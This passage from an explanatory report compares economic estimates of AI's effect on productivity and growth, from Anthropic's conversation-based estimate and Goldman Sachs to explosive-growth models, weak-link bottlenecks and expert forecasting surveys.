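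The largest estimated time savings come from Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* (November 2025), which drew on 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude itself estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, about 90 minutes on average, and how long it took with AI. The typical saving was about 80 percent. Anthropic matched the tasks to occupations, weighted them by working time and pay, and assumed no gain on tasks missing from the sample. If every firm used current models in this way within ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster and TFP about 1.1 points faster.

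An 80 percent time saving means a worker does five times as much work per hour. Anthropic uses the natural logarithm of that speed-up, which is about 1.6. Dividing the ten-year gain of 18 percent by 1.6 gives the share of American pay that goes to the tasks in its sample, roughly 11 percent. Penn Wharton puts the share of GDP affected by AI at just under 10 percent, so nearly all the difference between the two estimates, apart from the speed of adoption, comes from the size of the saving.

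| | Exposed work | Share of it that AI takes on | Saving in labour time or cost | Addition to TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 point a year |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising | 25%, rising to 40% | 0.15 point a year to 2035 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 point a year |
| Anthropic (2025) | about 11%, implied | all | 80% | 1.1 points a year |

The 80 percent figure almost certainly overstates the time saved at work, because it leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's output after the conversation ends, and because people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks and found them only slightly worse than the developers' own at ranking tasks by length, but it had no such check for other kinds of work. Anthropic calls the 1.8 points an exercise, not a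 prediction.

In January 2026, Anthropic adjusted the estimate by multiplying each time saving by Claude's success rate on that kind of task. This reduced the figure from 1.8 points to 1.2. For businesses that connect Claude to their own software, it was 1.0.

Anthropic also allowed for bottlenecks, the tasks within a job that AI doesn't speed up. It calculated the speed-up *S* for a whole occupation as

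$$S = \left(\sum_i w_i s_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where *w* is the share of time a task takes, *s* is how many times faster AI makes it, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Suppose a teacher spends half the day preparing lessons, which AI makes five times faster, and half in the classroom, where it changes nothing. The original method corresponds to σ = 1 and makes the teacher 2.2 times as productive. With σ = 0.5 the answer is 1.7, which is also what the clock would show if an eight-hour day shrank to four hours and 48 minutes.

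With σ = 0.5, the economy-wide gain falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 point a year, and accounting for the success rates lowers it to between 0.6 and 0.8. That is roughly 0.4 or 0.5 point of TFP, close to what Aghion and Bunel's formula gives with a more defensible exposed share. The estimate also depends heavily on how Anthropic treats rare uses. Anthropic counts only tasks that appear at least 200 times in a million conversations, and lowering that threshold to 15 would raise the unadjusted estimate from 1.8 points to about 5.

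The formula can also be misapplied when savings are large. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which reports an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a projected productivity gain of 175 percent and a labour share of 57 percent to get about 20 percent over ten years. This leaves out which tasks are profitable to automate, and it treats the productivity gain as a cost saving, although no cost can fall by more than 100 percent. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64 percent. With that saving and Acemoglu's estimate that 23 percent of the tasks are profitable to automate, the same calculation gives 1.7 percent.

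Goldman's 1.5 points come from a different method. For workers who keep their jobs, Hatzius and colleagues use studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, which generally found that output per worker grew 2 to 3 points a year faster after adoption. This gain accounts for most of the estimate, which would still be 1.2 points if AI displaced nobody. The studies are a shaky basis for an economy-wide forecast, because firms that adopt a technology early may be better run and might have grown faster anyway, and some of their growth may come at the expense of competitors. Hatzius and colleagues themselves say that results for older AI are hard to extrapolate.

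### How soon firms use it

Arnon adds an adoption rate to Acemoglu's formula. If *G* is the gain once every firm that can profit from AI has adopted it, and *a* is the share of that adoption completed so far, then AI has raised TFP by *G* × *a*. The boost to growth in a given year depends on how much *a* rises that year, so it is largest when adoption is fastest and disappears when adoption is complete.

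Arnon bases the shape of the adoption curve on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. About ten years after each became a mass-market product, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using it, and adoption then slowed sharply. Generative AI has started somewhat faster, with 26 percent of workers using it on the job in the second half of 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out.

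On this basis, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and 0.18 in 2030. The boost peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, when firms are adopting AI fastest, and falls to about 0.1 by the end of the 2030s as fewer profitable uses remain. Just under 0.04 points of the boost is permanent, because the industries most exposed to AI tend to have faster productivity growth and AI makes them a larger part of the economy.

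Arnon projects lasting gains in the level of output, which would be 1.5 percent higher by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. In a very preliminary analysis, Penn Wharton estimates that these gains could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035. CBO's rule of thumb of $300 billion for each tenth of a percentage point gives a similar figure.

Goldman's 1.5 points apply to a different decade. Hatzius and colleagues start their ten years when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, because productivity took off at that point with the electric motor and the personal computer, about 20 years after each was invented. If generative AI followed the same timetable, counting from the release of ChatGPT, the boom would begin in the early 2040s, after CBO's projection ends. Hatzius and colleagues think AI could spread faster because it is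 so easy to use, but they calculate that the annual boost would be half as large if the gains took 20 years to arrive, and a third as large if they took 30.

Goldman Sachs's estimate for the world, a 7 percent rise in GDP worth almost $7 trillion, is also a potential gain with no fixed date. Its economists estimate that AI would raise productivity growth by an average of 1.4 percentage points a year for ten years across the countries they cover, which would compound to about 15 percent. They do not explain why the gain in world GDP is only about half as large. In 2023 the bank considered these effects too uncertain to include in its main economic forecasts.

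Goldman Sachs later published a forecast with dates, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, in which AI has a measurable effect from 2027 and adds 0.4 percentage points to annual US growth by 2034. It still assumes that AI could eventually automate about a quarter of work in advanced economies. Joseph Briggs, an economist who co-wrote both this forecast and the 2023 report, said a year later in Goldman Sachs' *AI is showing very positive signs of boosting GDP* that AI had not had much effect on productivity so far but that the early signals were very positive.

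Goldman's 0.4 percentage point figure is the one to compare with Penn Wharton's. At its peak, Penn Wharton's 0.2 percentage point boost to TFP growth would add about 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth once investment had responded, so the two forecasts are fairly close for the early 2030s. They differ more about later years, since Penn Wharton expects the boost to be shrinking by 2034.

Acemoglu and Briggs set out their disagreement in June 2024 in a Goldman publication, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, as technology companies prepared to spend more than $1 trillion on AI. Acemoglu expected only limited gains for the US economy over the next decade, while Briggs was more optimistic about AI's eventual benefits. Both could be right if most of the gains come after the first ten years.

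Forecasts can differ widely because of assumed adoption speed alone. Filippucci and colleagues applied Acemoglu's framework industry by industry, in work summarised in SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*. They estimated that AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain if firms adopted it slowly, and 1.3 points if they adopted it quickly. The range was 0.2 to 0.8 points for Italy and Japan, which have less of the finance and technology work suited to AI.

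### Displaced workers and new kinds of work

In Goldman's baseline, AI displaces 7 percent of workers, most of whom find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. AI creates some of these jobs directly, as the internet created web design, and higher incomes create others by raising spending. Displacement and re-employment together add only about 0.3 point to the annual boost. The total boost would rise from 1.5 to 2.4 points if AI displaced many more people and they found other work.

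Hatzius and colleagues acknowledge a reason to doubt that workers displaced by AI will find other useful work. Earlier research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that technology created work for Americans roughly as fast as it destroyed it until about 1980, but has destroyed it faster since then. Acemoglu's own AI estimate is open to the same doubt, because Hulten's theorem also assumes that displaced workers find other useful work.

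New products and tasks are a larger omission. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity. His estimate counts only two of them, taking over tasks and making people better at the tasks they keep, so it leaves out the value of things that nobody could make or do before. Arnon says the Penn Wharton projection leaves this out too, along with changes in product quality and any effect of AI on innovation. Aghion and Bunel say their 0.68-point estimate may be a lower bound because it excludes AI's help in producing ideas, but they also warn that a few dominant technology firms could slow growth by keeping out competitors.

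Comparing AI with past technologies avoids this omission, because the historical record includes the new products and industries those technologies brought. Aghion and Bunel find that annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s and by 0.8 point during the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. Goldman's 1.5-point estimate for AI matches its own estimate of the gains from electric motors and personal computers. But these comparisons assume that AI will matter as much as electricity or the computer, and Acemoglu's small estimates are a reason to doubt that.

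## Why do some researchers expect growth many times faster?

Acemoglu, Penn Wharton and Goldman Sachs estimate the effects of AI taking over some tasks while people do the rest. Other researchers ask what would happen if AI could do nearly all tasks. Some think world output could then grow by 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the modern rate. They call this explosive growth. At 30 percent a year, output doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with 23 years at 3 percent.

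Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, illustrates the pace with the spread of electricity. Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to bring it to factories and homes, and at ten times the speed they would have taken seven years. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review for Epoch AI, count growth as explosive only if output exceeds its previous peak by 30 percent, so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't qualify.

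These researchers consider global growth over the rest of the century, with AI that can replace most workers. CBO's estimate covers ten years in the United States and AI applications already in production, so explosive growth could happen even if its estimate is right.

### What changes when investment can produce workers

In the textbook growth model, capital has an exponent of about one third, so if an economy doubles its capital while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by about 26 percent (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). A second doubling adds another 26 percent but takes twice as many new machines. In Davidson's example, a billion good laptops, given to the people who can use them best, would raise world output. The next billion would raise it by less, and after ten billion hardly anyone would be left to benefit. The gains shrink because people are the scarce input and investment cannot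 produce more of them.

Now suppose that AI, with robots where necessary, can do anything a worker can. Investment can then increase labour as well as capital, and doubling both doubles output. Returns to investment no longer diminish, so growth can continue at a rate that depends on how cheap an AI worker is. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this rate exceeds 30 percent a year, even with no new technology, if

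$$c \le 150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where *c* is the cost in dollars of an AI that does one person's work and *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. From the price of chips in 2023 and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, they put *c* at about $15,000. Investing 20 percent of output would then be enough, and Western countries have historically saved about that much.

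The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much as assumed, which is within the range of estimates, *c* rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. However, the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would offset a tenfold difference in a little over eight years.

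Growth could accelerate further if AI also did research. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use imply that doubling research effort eventually raises total factor productivity by only about 25 percent. Even so, doubling capital, labour and research together would multiply output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Because output would rise by more than inputs, each round of investment would fund a proportionally larger one, and the growth rate would increase.

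In general, growth accelerates if

$$\beta + 0.32 > 1$$

where β is the combined exponent on all the inputs that investment can increase, and 0.32 measures the returns to research. With human labour fixed, β is about one third and the sum is 0.65, so investment alone doesn't make growth accelerate today. With AI workers, β could be close to 1. It could fall as low as 0.68 before the acceleration disappeared, which leaves some room for land and other inputs that nobody can build.

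Taken literally, this equation implies that output would reach infinity on a particular date, which Davidson lists among the objections to such models. A more sensible reading is that growth would speed up until something other than labour became scarce.

### Davidson's argument from history

In his full report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson argues that a similar feedback loop has operated before. Ten thousand years ago, world output took about 3,000 years to double. Some ideas improved farming, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose. New ideas then made people richer instead of more numerous, and growth per person in the leading economies settled at about 2 percent a year. AI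 could restart the loop if better ideas led to more AI systems, which then produced more ideas.

The evidence for the older loop is suggestive but limited. Davidson cites a study of five regions that had developed in isolation. Their technology levels in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE, as the theory predicts, but five is a small sample. Estimates of output before modern times are also very uncertain. Many economists instead attribute the acceleration to a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution, which gives less reason to expect AI to repeat it.

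Davidson gives at least a 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100. He combines a chance of more than 30 percent that human-level AI arrives early enough with a chance of more than a third that explosive growth follows if it does. The AI would have to replace people in most jobs, including advanced scientific research, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories. He also gives at least a 25 percent chance that growth slows until, by 2100, the world economy doubles only about every 50 years. In that case, falling birth rates would mean fewer new researchers while ideas get harder to find.

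### Epoch AI's review and its GATE model

Erdil and Besiroglu are more confident than Davidson. They weigh nine objections and rate five "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth: regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, slow automation, AI that developers cannot reliably control, and statistics that miss the growth. They rate the other four "very unlikely" to prevent it: research proving harder than expected, people preferring things made by people, the record of earlier technologies, and physical limits.

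Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless conclude that explosive growth this century is only about as likely as not, even if AI that can do most or all work arrives. Several small risks can add up to a large one. For example, if five independent objections each had a one-in-five chance of being decisive, there would be only a 33 percent chance that none of them was. But Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are not independent, because AI that was very good at solving problems would help to overcome many of the obstacles at once. They consider a probability of explosive growth below 20 percent unreasonably low.

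*GATE* (2025), a technical paper from Epoch AI, describes a simulation of the whole process. Investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. The computing power used to train and run AI determines which tasks it can do, and the portion used to run it also determines how many "digital workers" are available. These work alongside people and machines to produce output, part of which is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner sets investment to give a typical household the best possible lifetime consumption.

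In these simulations, growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3 percent during automation, according to Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025). In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with the standard settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and that growth above 30 percent requires AI to be able to do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They also tried a more pessimistic version, in which AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated, and it became explosive around full automation.

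The model forecasts the near future badly. Its standard settings produce world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. The simulated planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, half of what the world's workers earn in a year. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world is investing too little, but it may be better evidence that investors know about obstacles the model leaves out.

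GATE leaves out robots, shortages of training data and competition between companies. It also assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough computing power and better software, so its results are not evidence that full automation will happen. Some omissions make its growth estimates too low, most importantly the lack of technological progress outside AI. Epoch AI says that the results are not its own forecasts and that the numbers are less reliable than the general patterns.

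### Weak links

Most economists who doubt explosive growth point to bottlenecks. Suppose a drug company's work is half designing drugs and half testing them, and it needs both. If *a* is its productivity at design and *b* its productivity at testing, one simple way to combine them is the harmonic mean:

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/a + 1/b}$$

With *a* and *b* both equal to 1, output is 1. If AI makes design infinitely productive, 1/*a* falls to zero and output rises only to 2. This example uses Anthropic's bottleneck formula with σ = 0.5.

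Erdil and Besiroglu accept this kind of formula but reach a different conclusion from it, partly because they let people change tasks. If all the designers become equally good testers, *b* doubles and output rises to 4. The gains also grow quickly as the share of work that still needs people shrinks:

| Share of work that still needs people | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining work | Time in which the larger gain must arrive for growth to average 30% a year |
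|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 5 years |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times | 11 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 18 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times | 23 years |

These are upper limits, because no AI will be infinitely productive. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could simulate at most about 100 million workers. The figures also depend on how easily one task can substitute for another. If substitution is harder, with σ at one third, the 16 in the table falls to 8. Erdil and Besiroglu consider that setting pessimistic, but they base their view on estimates of how easily machines replace labour in general, rather than how easily tasks replace one another.

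Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose evidence on steady growth supports CBO's caution, calls such bottlenecks "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers do calculations almost instantly, but people still have to decide which ones are worth doing. Jones therefore thinks large gains will have to wait until AI can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks. Conversable Economist gives the practical implication in the title *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

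*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes weak links in a model, based on American data, in which AI gradually automates both production and research. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), the paper projects that output will be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, that adds a little under 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, similar to the forecasts from Penn Wharton and Goldman Sachs for the early 2030s.

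The same paper contains a much faster scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow and forecasts at least 30 percent by then, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

The dispute is more about how long bottlenecks will last than whether they exist. In the example above, automating half of all work can at most quadruple output, however good the AI becomes. Explosive growth depends on AI taking over most of the remaining work within a decade or two. Success at writing software or proving theorems is only indirect evidence about whether that will happen, because the last tasks to be automated will probably be those least like software and mathematics.

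### Regulation, physical limits and slow adoption

Governments could slow growth by restricting the training of powerful AI or keeping it out of courtrooms and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that a lasting worldwide ban would be hard to maintain, because the rewards for breaking it would be enormous and the cost of training AI keeps falling. They note that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution but failed to keep its technology at home. But regulation can slow growth without stopping AI from spreading. A law requiring a person to approve every prescription or court ruling creates a weak link. Customers can also create one by preferring humans, as they do when they pay to watch human chess players although computers play better.

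Physical limits seem less likely to prevent rapid growth in the near term. Cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the planet carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. Even without any gain in efficiency, that leaves room for output to grow more than fiftyfold. Growth of 30 percent a year would use up that room in about 16 years, so these limits wouldn't prevent explosive growth from starting, though they would eventually end it. It is less clear how fast people could build the factories and power stations. China's economy sustained growth of around 10 percent a year while catching up with richer countries, and no large economy has come near 30 percent.

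If automation is slow, even a huge gain in output could mean much lower annual growth. A 10,000-fold rise over 80 years would average only 12 percent a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation, and they expect growth to be fastest near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. Their argument is much more about how soon AI will be able to do the work than how soon firms will reorganise to use it. So far, most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

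### What economists and AI researchers expect now

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked people to forecast American growth under three rates of AI progress. The respondents included 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and 38 highly accurate forecasters, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid scenario, it does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now.

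Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist expects annual growth by 2050 of 2 percent if AI progress is slow, 2.8 percent if it is moderate and 3.5 percent if it is rapid. The median AI expert expects 5.3 percent if progress is rapid. Economists gave moderate or rapid progress an average probability of 61 percent, but their median forecast with no scenario specified was only 2.5 percent.

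The AI in the rapid scenario is close to the kind that Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu have in mind, so most economists evidently reject the claim that such AI would make growth explosive by 2050. A median forecast of 3.5 percent doesn't rule out a small chance of 30 percent growth, though, and the economists' forecasts were much more spread out in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecasts. Karger and colleagues find that the experts' long-run disagreements come mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how soon they expect it to arrive.

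RAND's estimate falls between those of the two camps. It finds that annual growth would be 3.8 percentage points higher on average, with a median difference of 2.6 points, if AI completely replaced human workers than if it only assisted them. RAND assumes that the AI is safe and that firms deploy it successfully, and treats the result as an upper bound on the economic benefit.

Some AI researchers now expect the AI needed for such growth much sooner than they once did. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that human-level AI was about three decades away. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, had a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. That is still four years after CBO's projection ends.

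Erdil also gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years, in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that research speeds up enormously without more chips or much new data. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance above 50 percent. GATE leaves this scenario out because progress in the model depends on investment from a growing economy. Neither estimate is a forecast of GDP, since AI that surpassed every human expert would still need factories, laboratories and customers before output grew by 30 percent a year.

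Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.
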